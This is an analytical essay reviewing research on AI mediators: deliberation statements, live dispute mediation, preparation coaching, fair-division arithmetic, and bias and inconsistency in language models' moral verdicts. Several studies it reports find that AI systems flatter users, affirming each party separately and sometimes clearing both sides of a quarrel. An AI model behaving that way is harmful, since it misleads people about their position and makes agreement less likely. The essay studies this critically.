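The best-known experiment on AI mediation concerns political opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, present a Google DeepMind system that writes statements a divided group can endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process works like this:

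1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to select statements for the group.
5. The group ranks these, and each person privately criticises the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group ranks those.

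Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election in the third and fourth steps did most to produce statements that people endorsed. So the system seems to succeed more by checking every draft against every member's views than by drafting eloquently.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over amateurs who also had no criticisms from the group to work with. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly.

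The groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference in size between the two sides, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 percentage points. After people used the machine, the score rose by about eight points on average. It did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But groups also converged when they had preferred the human's statement, so most of the effect may come from the procedure, in which a mediator hears everyone in private and then drafts something for all of them.

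The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of the members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 36%.

Critics have mostly questioned the aim. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overvalues agreement and limits people to writing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites the researcher Volpe's point that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly, without giving up their own view.

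Other critics doubt that people's trust in the machine is justified. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted it because they misunderstood its design and thought it objective. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) also describes a survey of 1,850 Germans with less encouraging results for AI in deliberation, though the survey didn't test anything an AI had written. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never talk directly lose the chance to build a relationship.

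The main limit in applying this to mediation is that nobody in these groups had to give anything up. Mara and Jon could both endorse a statement that the dog matters to each of them and still have to decide where it lives.

### An AI mediator in a live dispute

Novices are a weak standard for judging machine mediators. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had novices mediate 98 live disputes between two people playing the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. When the mediator spoke at least once, 81% of the disputes settled, against 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison is rough, because mediators had more reason to speak when the talks were going badly. The novices also rated their own work more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

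The same researchers asked 106 people to compare a novice's intervention in a recorded dispute with one from GPT-4, and 71 preferred GPT-4's. In the live disputes, novices whose timing resembled GPT-4o's got better ratings from the parties. This may only mean that mediators have little reason to step in when a dispute is easy, so their timing looks alike.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch then put an AI mediator into the live dispute. They recruited 164 people online to play the seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers don't show anger and they wanted disputes heated enough to need a mediator. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, another online recruit mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator.

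The buyer wanted a refund. Each side had also posted a bad review of the other, and each could ask for an apology. The sellers divided 100 points among these issues by how much they cared about each, and could earn up to $3 extra for a deal that matched their priorities. If either side walked away, the seller got no bonus. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side's points were divided, which a real mediator has to find out through questions and private meetings.

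The AI mediator used separate models to decide when to speak and what to say. After each message, GPT-5-mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. Its instructions were nearly the same as the human mediators' and listed reasons to step in, such as personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding, unreasonable demands or a request from a party. GPT-5, a larger and slower model, wrote a message only if the score was above 7, which kept the chat moving. Hale and Gratch took this threshold from earlier work on recorded disputes, where it had produced more interventions in the talks that failed.

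| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in impasse rates were not statistically significant. Because the groups were so small, the results are consistent with an AI mediator either lowering the impasse rate by 25 percentage points or raising it by 11, compared with no mediator.

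The effect on emotion was clearer. GPT-4.1 scored the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. After the AI's messages, negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness combined) fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where GPT-5-mini would have called for an intervention. The unmediated disputes are a useful comparison because people sometimes calm down after an outburst without help.

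The result mainly concerns anger, since GPT-4.1's labels hardly matched human ratings of fear and sadness. It also covers only what the seller wrote next. A seller who has just read a proposal about return postage will probably reply about postage, and will sound calmer whether or not they feel calmer.

The AI's suggestions were also more specific. In one message it suggested either a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund with both reviews updated. A human mediator, by contrast, told the parties that both would "have to make some compromises".

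Such packages help most when integrative potential (IP), the scope for trades, is high. Hale and Gratch measured it by comparing the points each side gave to the four issues:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here b and s are the buyer's and seller's lists of points. The result is 0 if their priorities are identical and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. The AI buyer always put 57 points on the refund and 13 to 16 on each of the other issues. The potential is 0.08 against a seller who puts all 100 points on refusing the refund, but 0.77 against one who cares only about getting the buyer's bad review removed, because they can trade the refund for the review.

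When the potential was high, sellers scored more points with the AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides' combined points were also higher, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). This analysis left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the AI found gains the parties would have missed on their own.

Hale and Gratch note that the AI proposed solutions so often that its approach was closer to evaluative mediation, although it was instructed to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. They don't report whether the sellers found the process fair or felt pressured. Another difficulty is that the buyer, who had to consent to every deal, was also an AI, and one language model may accept another's compromise more readily than an angry customer would.

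### Preparing for the talks

A machine may be more useful before the parties meet. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus had 38 students prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator.

The AI system used GPT-4o in four roles: talking to the student, estimating the student's preferences and mood, approving or rejecting each message before the student saw it, and writing a report for the human mediator who would run the joint session. The system was instructed to introduce itself as the student's mediator and not to mention being an AI unless asked, which makes its trust scores harder to interpret.

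Trust in the mediator rose by about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale, both among students who had talked to an AI and among those who had talked to a person. Confidence that the talks would turn out well for everyone rose by 0.80 with the AI and 0.73 with a person. Only the students who had talked to a person became significantly more confident about negotiating, and only the AI group felt significantly better prepared to stick to their principles and handle frustration. Neither group felt significantly readier to understand the roommates' point of view, which is one of the main reasons to prepare people.

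The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. This is an easier task than reading Jon's reply, because the students were answering direct questions about chores and guests and had no reason to hide what they wanted.

But the AI also flattered the students, affirming what they had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students who had used the AI then rated the three issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important (by 0.36). Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that students using the AI were becoming entrenched. That is plausible, although a student might also rate quiet hours more highly after working out why they matter. If Mara and Jon each prepared with such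 a coach, both might become more attached to the home.

The checking model rejected only 2.6% of the AI's messages. A single "that's reasonable" does no harm, so checking messages one at a time misses a pattern of such remarks.

Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the instructions and tested the system on 22 more students. The new version had to affirm less, challenge vague answers, and ask questions such as whether the roommate might see this completely differently. The checker also had to reject messages that offered only approval. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human mediators' level.

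The students' confidence about negotiating still rose significantly, but their trust in the mediator did not. People may warm less to a coach who challenges them, though with 22 students the lack of a significant rise could also be chance. More importantly, Bergen and Kraus fixed the flattery but don't report whether the students' positions still hardened, which was the problem the flattery seemed to cause. No student in either study went on to negotiate.

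### Improving a deal already made

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, brought in the AI only after the parties had struck a deal. In their experiment, 344 people bargained with each other in pairs, by text, over the sale of a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business wanted.

In one group, the pairs kept whatever deal they reached. In the other, after a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, then proposed a revised agreement. The original deal stood unless both accepted the revision.

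The method comes from the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa and relies on some secrets becoming safe to reveal after an agreement. A buyer who needs the domain for an imminent product launch hides the deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline. If the seller also wants a quick sale, both gain from setting an early date.

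Both people accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs that received one. On a seven-point scale, people who were offered a revision rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on average, compared with 4.90 in the other group. They rated its fairness at 5.55, compared with 4.84. The AI did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms about when and how the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer, and what the seller guaranteed.

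Earlier software had much less success with the same idea. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements reached a better one. Those systems relied on scores people gave their preferences before the talks, and sent the parties back to bargain over any improvement. After the talks, the AI asked the parties about their wishes in ordinary conversation and wrote the new terms for them.

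Some of the rise in satisfaction may have come from the attention people received in the interview, because the other group had none. People also like to receive a proposal that promises to benefit both sides, and many of the added terms would appear in any standard contract. Satisfaction isn't a reliable guide to how well people did, either. In another study that Yang and Nyarko describe, more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when an AI negotiated for them.

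The domain sale also involved no grievance. Because both sides must accept any revision, neither can end up with a deal they like less than the first one. This is a strength when they made the first deal freely, but it would do little for Jon if he gave up the home out of fear. Mara could reject any revision that returned part of it to him, and the original terms would stand.

### Beyond role-play

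*SpeakSoftly* (2026) comes closer to Mara and Jon's situation because it studied 18 real couples. While they argued by text, an AI prompted them to use nonviolent communication, a method for stating feelings and needs without blame. Empathetic prompts worked best. The couples tried the system in simulated and real-life conflicts, and the pattern of results differed. This is a small study of a writing aid, but it suggests role-play may not predict what happens when people argue about their own lives.

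Real stakes could change the results in either direction. About half of the disputes in Hale and Gratch's study ended in impasse, even though an impasse cost the seller a bonus of up to $3, so role-play can evidently make people somewhat stubborn. People dividing a home have more reason to settle, but they also have more to be angry about, and may resent a machine's repeated suggestions in a way that paid volunteers do not.

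A trained mediator would also be much harder for a machine to beat than the novices. The professionals in Bergen and Kraus's study only prepared people for talks that never took place. In a live dispute, a facilitative mediator might deliberately suggest few trade-offs and still help the parties find some, so a fair trial would have to judge the agreements rather than count the suggestions.

All these experiments with live talks used text, which probably favours the machine. It can read a long message and write a polished answer in seconds, while a human mediator loses tone of voice, eye contact and the ability to let a silence last. The results are still relevant to online services, where people already negotiate by typing. They are weak evidence about mediation by video or in person, where an AI would have to follow people who interrupt each other and decide when to cut in.

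Nobody has yet checked whether the agreements last. The researchers collected their ratings within minutes of the talks, and no seller had to send a refund or hand over a domain. A small-claims service could find out by randomly assigning willing parties to an AI mediator, a trained mediator or direct negotiation. Six months later, it could ask them whether the money had arrived, whether anyone had gone back to court, and whether each person would sign the same agreement again.

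## Can a machine judge whether a settlement is fair?

A program can check exactly whether a division of property meets a stated definition of fairness, but not whether the preferences the parties entered are their real ones. A language model can process the whole story, but its verdict often depends on who tells it and how. Mediators have argued for more than forty years about whether they should concern themselves with the fairness of the outcome.

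### Does the mediator answer for the result?

In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, Susskind (1981) argued that mediation of disputes over dams and power stations should not be judged only by whether both sides like the agreement and it holds, as people assume it can be in labour disputes. His reason was that many of the people who live with the result take no part in the negotiations. In the Foothills case, a congressman mediated a dispute over a dam near Denver. The agreement risked severe water shortages, yet the residents who used and paid for the water had no chance to choose anyone to speak for them. At Brayton Point in Massachusetts, mediation helped to switch a power station from oil to coal, and the parties gave little thought to acid rain elsewhere in the Northeast.

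Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should worry about unrepresented groups, missed gains, long-term effects and precedents, and should want agreements that are "just and stable". He accepted that mediators who intervene this forcefully may struggle to keep the parties' trust.

Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that such a person is no longer a mediator. In his view, people confide in a mediator because the mediator doesn't want any particular outcome. If the mediator does want one, each party has to wonder whether their confidences are safe, and whether the mediator has ordered the agenda or timed the meetings to weaken objections.

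Stulberg also thought nobody could carry out the duties Susskind proposed. A mediator doesn't know what absent people would have said or what they care about most. To show that no better agreement was available, the mediator would have to examine every possible solution and the preferences of everyone affected. Even a mediator who found the best outcome would have no authority to insist on it. Stulberg wrote that if mediation can't protect the public in some kind of dispute, people should use another procedure for that kind of dispute. Stulberg (2012) compared a mediator who isn't neutral to a bully or a philosopher king.

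Stulberg did, however, want mediators to speak up. Suppose an employer and a union agree on a racially discriminatory hiring policy. He would have the mediator press them on whether the policy is legal, whether they would accept the principle behind it if everyone followed it, whether their own members would support it, and whether it serves their long-term interests. If they still want it, the mediator can withdraw, but as a matter of personal conscience, not as part of the job.

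Stulberg has the better argument about authority, at least for a couple like Mara and Jon, who never asked anyone to decide what they deserve. Susskind's worry about absent people still applies to divorce, because children have to live with arrangements they didn't negotiate. Both approaches require someone to notice when the terms look wrong. A machine could flag such terms and ask Stulberg's questions under either approach, but having it steer the parties towards terms it rates as fair would mean adopting Susskind's.

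Many mediators avoid the question of whether a settlement is fair. In Wolters Kluwer's *More on Mediator "Fairness"*, a Canadian commercial mediator who has handled about 4,000 cases recalls often telling upset parties that fairness, like beauty, "is in the eye of the beholder". If that is true, a program could ask each party to express their view of fairness in numbers.

### What a program can calculate

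Mathematicians who study fair division have precisely defined three ideas that people often confuse. A division has equal value if both people rate their own shares equally highly. It is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's share. It wastes nothing if no other division would make one person better off without making the other worse off.

Checking only that a settlement gives both people equal value, or only that it wastes nothing, is a weak test of fairness. As Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, throwing everything away gives both people equal value, and giving everything to one person wastes nothing.

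Adjusted Winner, a procedure that Brams and Taylor devised, passes all three tests and splits at most one item. Each person divides 100 points among the items. The procedure gives each item to whoever put more points on it, then moves items, or parts of them, from the person who is ahead until both have the same total. Aziz and colleagues proved that no other procedure passes all three tests and splits at most one item, apart from versions that break ties differently. New York University patented Adjusted Winner, and people have used it in divorces.

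Suppose Mara and Jon enter these points:

| | Home | Savings | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Jon | 35 | 50 | 15 |

Mara first receives the home and the dog, worth 80 points to her, and Jon receives the savings, worth 50 to him. Because Mara is ahead, the program transfers value to Jon, starting with the item on which their ratings are closest. The ratio of her points to his is about 1.3 for the home (45/35) and 2.3 for the dog (35/15). Each point Mara gives up in the home is worth 0.78 of a point to Jon, compared with 0.43 for the dog, so she loses less if the transfer comes from the home.

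If x is the fraction of the home that moves, the totals are equal when

80 − 45x = 50 + 35x

This gives x = 0.375, so Mara keeps the dog and 62.5% of the home, and Jon gets the savings and 37.5% of the home. Each has 63.1 points, compared with 50 if they had split everything in half. Neither envies the other, because each would value the other's share at only 36.9 points. In practice, Mara might buy out Jon's part of the home, or they might sell it and divide the money.

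This is a good result, and the couple can check it by hand. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) argues that people are more likely to feel that a division is fair when they have stated their own preferences and can verify the guarantees.

### When Jon is afraid to ask

Now suppose Jon wants exactly the same things but is afraid to ask for the home. He enters 10 points for the home, 75 for the savings and 15 for the dog.

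Mara again receives the home and the dog, for 80 points. Jon receives the savings, which now count for 75. The ratio for the home has risen to 4.5, so this time the program moves part of the dog:

80 − 35y = 75 + 15y

With y = 0.1, Mara gets the whole home and 90% of the dog's value. Jon gets the savings and the other 10%, perhaps five weeks a year with the dog. By the program's measures, each receives 76.5 points, with no envy and no waste.

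The arithmetic is correct, but by Jon's true values his share is worth 50 + 1.5 = 51.5 points. That is 25 points less than Mara has, and nearly 12 less than he would have had under the honest division. The division is also wasteful, because both would gain if Jon gave back his part of the dog in return for 5% of the home. It still passes only the test for envy, and narrowly, since Jon values Mara's share at 48.5. If he had been more frightened and entered 1 for the home and 84 for the savings, his share would have been worth about 48 to him, and he would have envied Mara's.

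His fear also makes the settlement look better. The reported totals rise from 63.1 to 76.5 because the couple now seem to want different things. The measure of integrative potential in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* would rise from 0.18 to 0.47.

Aziz and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only for the values people declare. They also studied the risk that people misreport to gain an advantage. If Mara knew Jon's honest points, she could enter 36 for the home, 45 for the savings and 19 for the dog. She would then keep the dog and 93% of the home, worth 76.8 points to her, while Jon's share would be worth 52.5 to him. Jon can protect himself by reporting honestly, because that guarantees him at least half of the total by his own values, whatever Mara enters. Aziz and colleagues also show that, with a suitable rule for ties, there is always a pair of reports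 that neither person can gain by changing alone. The resulting division is free of envy and waste by their true values.

None of this helps someone who misreports to stay safe. The theory assumes that each person wants as many points as possible, but Jon wants Mara not to be angry.

A program could still help the mediator notice the problem by rerunning the division with different figures and showing how much the result depends on each one. In this case, Jon would receive over a third of the home if he valued it at 35, but none of it at 10. The mediator could then ask him in private how he arrived at 10.

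### What the points leave out

Honest people also change their minds. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* reports a correlation of only 0.58 between participants' preference rankings before and after the dispute in the jersey experiment. Participants may have learned what they wanted by arguing about it, or adjusted their wishes to what they got. Either way, a settlement that gave both sides equal value under their initial preferences might not do so under their later ones.

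The method also assumes that the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts. Mara might want the dog only if she keeps the garden, so her 35 points for the dog mean little until she knows who gets the home. And 63 of Mara's points equal 63 of Jon's only because the program gave each of them 100 to distribute. The points don't show whether Jon would be sleeping on a friend's sofa without the savings while Mara merely likes having a reserve. They also don't show who paid the deposit or who gave up a job to move.

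Children are the most serious omission. A couple could enter "weekends with our daughter" as an item, and the program would divide it like any other. The result would reflect how much each parent wants the weekends, but not whether the child can get to school on Mondays or dreads the journey. Susskind's absent residents have the same difficulty, because only the parties can enter points. A mediator can at least ask the parents about their child, even if, as Stulberg would answer, a mediator can't know what absent people want either.

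### Verdicts on who is in the wrong

A large language model can read about the deposit, the sofa and the school run, and explain in ordinary language why a settlement looks lopsided, without needing points. Much of the evidence on how well models judge such stories comes from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. The votes are imperfect evidence for mediation because they concern blame for past behaviour and rest on one person's account, and the majority can be wrong. But the forum has thousands of real quarrels, many between partners and relatives.

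Models are lenient towards the person telling the story. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, included posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Models cleared the writer 42% of the time on average, with a range of 18% to 65%.

Their verdicts also change with how the writer tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had one model rewrite 2,939 conflicts from the forum without altering the conflicts themselves. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged every version. Trivial edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the same model judged the same text twice. Retelling the story from a different point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%.

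Small remarks also shifted the verdict. Writers who admitted to having reacted the same way before tended to receive more blame, and remarks such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often backfired. A person might reasonably draw conclusions from either remark. But if Mara is good at describing a quarrel and Jon is defensive or too candid, a model could mistake the difference in skill for a difference in conduct.

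The wording of the task mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models 1,200 of these texts with three versions of the instructions, which differed, for example, in whether the explanation came before the verdict. A model gave the same verdict under all three versions only 35.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably arose because one version allowed a free-form answer, which another model then had to sort into categories. Even so, a developer who changes the order of two instructions could change who appears to be at fault without either party knowing.

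The verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases. Those are also the cases in which a mediator would most want a second opinion.

These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may be more consistent. Any service can test a model's consistency by giving it the same case several times in different words. If the verdict changes, the service shouldn't rely on the model for that case.

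### Gender, culture and dialect

Models' verdicts can also favour one kind of person over another. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 11,270 quarrels from the same forum. They had GPT-4o rewrite each quarrel in four versions, one for each combination of the narrator's and the other person's gender, and asked four models who was in the wrong.

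Changing one person's gender altered between 5% and 19% of the verdicts, and most of the changes favoured women. When the narrator was made a woman, the odds that a model would blame her fell by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a larger effect, multiplying the odds that the model would blame the narrator by between 2.7 and 9.2. In one example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree will repay the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman.

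The overall effect was smaller than the multiples suggest. The models rarely blamed the narrator, and changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out, leaving a net shift of about two to five verdicts in a hundred. When the other person was a woman, the effect on blame was weaker in family conflicts but stronger in disputes about relationships and communication. Both effects would still work against Jon. A model would be slightly more likely to excuse Mara when she tells the story, and considerably more likely to blame Jon when he does. An older study, *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), also found that models favoured women most in relationship conflicts, followed by people with gender-neutral names and then men.

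A fixed allowance in favour of men would be a mistake, because gender bias differs between models. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) compares ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. Asked whether it was acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, GPT-5.5 gave an average agreement of 6.1 on a seven-point scale if the victim was a man and 1.0 if it was a woman. Llama 4 Scout always disagreed completely and DeepSeek V4-Flash always agreed completely, whatever the victim's gender. In a second task, guessing whether a boy or a girl had written a stereotyped sentence, some models leaned in opposite directions. Neither task resembles a divorce, but the differences suggest that a service has to test the particular model it uses and retest it after each update.

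Pronouns can affect whether a language model judges something to be fair. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, made 26 variants of each of 550 short sentences by changing pronouns and demographic markers, and found that these changes shifted fairness judgements in six model families.

There is less direct evidence on culture. Sharma and colleagues cite work in which models judged the forum's quarrels differently when the text was in another language. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites studies in which models' tendency to agree with the user differed between Arabic and English, and was particularly strong when the user appeared to be Hispanic. If Mara and Jon wrote to a machine mediator in different languages, it might favour one of them for that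 reason alone.

Language models can judge people by their style of writing, which is especially awkward in mediation, where a model may have to compare statements from both parties. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. Models rated the tweets in the African-American dialect as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive, and the gap grew when a model saw both tweets together. Additional training narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated the tweets separately, but did not do so consistently when it compared them directly.

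The tests used small or older models and covered traits, not who was right. But a mediator always has two people to compare, and misjudging whether one of them is aggressive is damaging.

### Hearing one party at a time

A machine that talks to each party in private avoids putting their messages side by side, but this exposes it to sycophancy.

Klem and Peters tested for this. They took 1,000 quarrels in which the forum had sided with the writer, paired each with a version told by the other person, and asked four models for a one-word verdict on each version. A model that clears both tellers has contradicted itself, or at least failed to find the fault that the forum found. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both in 43% of the pairs on its public chat page and in 82.3% through the programming interface that developers use to build products. For most of the models and measures they tested, however,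 the chat page was more sycophantic. A mediation company would normally build on the programming interface, so it may learn little about how its own product will behave by trying out a model on the chat page.

The effect of such agreement on people is well established. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight turns. Some talked to a model that affirmed their actions about as readily as leading commercial systems do, and the others talked to one that did not affirm them. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves as more in the right than the second did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

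In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a quarrel where the forum had judged their side wrong, and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at roughly 1.6 to 2.1 points on people's belief that they were in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points on their willingness to make amends. A warm, human style made no significant difference to either measure, so making a machine sound more neutral would probably not help.

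The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason: the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Much of a mediator's work is bringing that point of view into the conversation.

Suppose Mara tells a machine in a caucus that she has carried the household for years, and it replies that wanting the home is completely understandable. Jon tells it that he paid most of the deposit, and it replies that his frustration makes sense. Neither reply is false, and a kind human mediator might say the same. But Mara and Jon each return to the shared chat believing that the neutral third party is on their side, so they are less inclined to give way. Positions may have hardened after preparation with an AI, which would fit this pattern.

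People who consult a chatbot about a quarrel run the same risk, but a mediator has more influence because the parties expect it to have heard both sides. A machine mediator therefore shouldn't comment on the merits to either party until it has heard both. Before then, it can ask what the other person would say, or what a fair-minded friend of both would think. Once it has both accounts, it can run the case again with the names, genders and order of the accounts swapped. If its view stays the same, that view may still be wrong, but it doesn't depend on who spoke first.

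### Being heard

In research on process fairness, "voice" means a person's chance to state their case before a decision. Stulberg's questions about a partisan mediator make a useful checklist here: who chose the agenda, whether the order of topics favours someone, whether the meeting times suit both sides and whether secrets stay secret. A machine could check parts of this well. It can count how often the mediator interrupted each person, or point out that the parties discussed the home for an hour and the savings for two minutes.

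Equal counts don't prove that both were heard, as Jon's short replies show. Asking people whether they felt heard is useful, but it doesn't settle the matter either. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the affirming replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A machine can therefore get good ratings for its process by agreeing with each party separately, while making agreement between them less likely.

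*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes the attraction of such AI as feeling understood without the work that normally requires, such as explaining oneself, listening and taking the risk of opening up. In mediation, that work is often what changes the relationship. If Jon feels understood by a machine in a private chat, he may feel better, but Mara still doesn't know that he wants the home.

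A more demanding test would be whether anything one party said was understood by the other or changed the terms. Mediators who use looping already test their own understanding in a similar way. A service could ask Mara to describe what Jon needs from the division and let Jon correct her, if he is safe enough to do so honestly.

A machine can also do more harm when people think it is fair. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written theirs. The label did not significantly change how far the reply swayed them, so telling parties that they are dealing with a machine would not be enough to protect them from its flattery. But the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more an affirming reply convinced them that they were right, and the less willing it made them to repair the relationship.

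This supports the critics' worry about people's trust in the Habermas Machine. It also gives a mediation service reason to be careful about advertising its machine as unbiased. If Mara believes the machine is unbiased, she will hear "that's completely understandable" as a ruling.

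## Is delegation wrong even if the machine performs well?

Suppose developers fix these faults, so that their machine interprets Jon's four words as well as a good mediator would, asks him the right question in private, catches coercion as often as the best human screeners, and favours neither party. No such machine exists, but imagining one shows which objections would remain even with better engineering.

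Critics often mix objections to how well a machine performs with objections to delegation itself. The Canadian mediator Hasselfield (2023), in *Human mediators vs. artificial intelligence*, objected that an AI can't pick up on resentment, frustration or anger. This objection is about performance, and for anger it is already out of date. She also objected that an AI is "heartless" and can't share experiences with the parties. A better model would not obviously change that.

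### Tasks that demand wisdom

The best-known objection in principle comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In 1966 he created ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that even colleagues confided in ELIZA and asked for privacy to do so, and that some psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients. This alarmed Weizenbaum, who argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep some tasks from computers even if computers can do them.

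Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, reproduces a central passage, which concerns judges and psychiatrists. It contains this argument:

1. Some tasks demand wisdom.
2. Nobody now knows how to make a computer wise.
3. Therefore "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

Because of the word "now", the argument no longer holds if somebody builds a wise machine. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) treats this as a research goal and collects psychologists' accounts of wisdom, which include intellectual humility, allowing for different values, and coping with uncertainty. A machine that matched a good mediator would have to behave in these ways, for example by treating its reading of Jon as uncertain and asking him whether it was right. So anyone who grants that the machine performs this well also grants that it acts wisely.

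Another of Weizenbaum's arguments applies however well the machine performs. He wrote that even a computer's correct decisions would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) defended his book against a hostile review by McCarthy, an AI pioneer at Stanford. He put no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because it learns about the world differently from a human being. According to the book, people know some things only because they have a human body, or because other people have treated them as human beings.

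Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, restated the argument in three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because no language can describe some parts of human experience.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

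McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, rejected the claim about understanding. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind have very different experiences from others, yet many come to see the world in a surprisingly similar way. The comparison with machines is imperfect, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies and grow up among people. Language models have a different advantage: they learn from an enormous amount of writing about human lives, including fear and divorce. This knowledge is second-hand, but so is much of a mediator's, since a mediator who has never been afraid of a spouse has to learn about that fear from people who have.

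If a gap in the machine's understanding leads it to ask Jon the wrong question, that is a fault in performance, which is ruled out by the assumption that the machine performs well. If the gap never affects what the machine does, it is hard to say what Jon loses, unless the harm lies in getting this kind of help from a machine at all.

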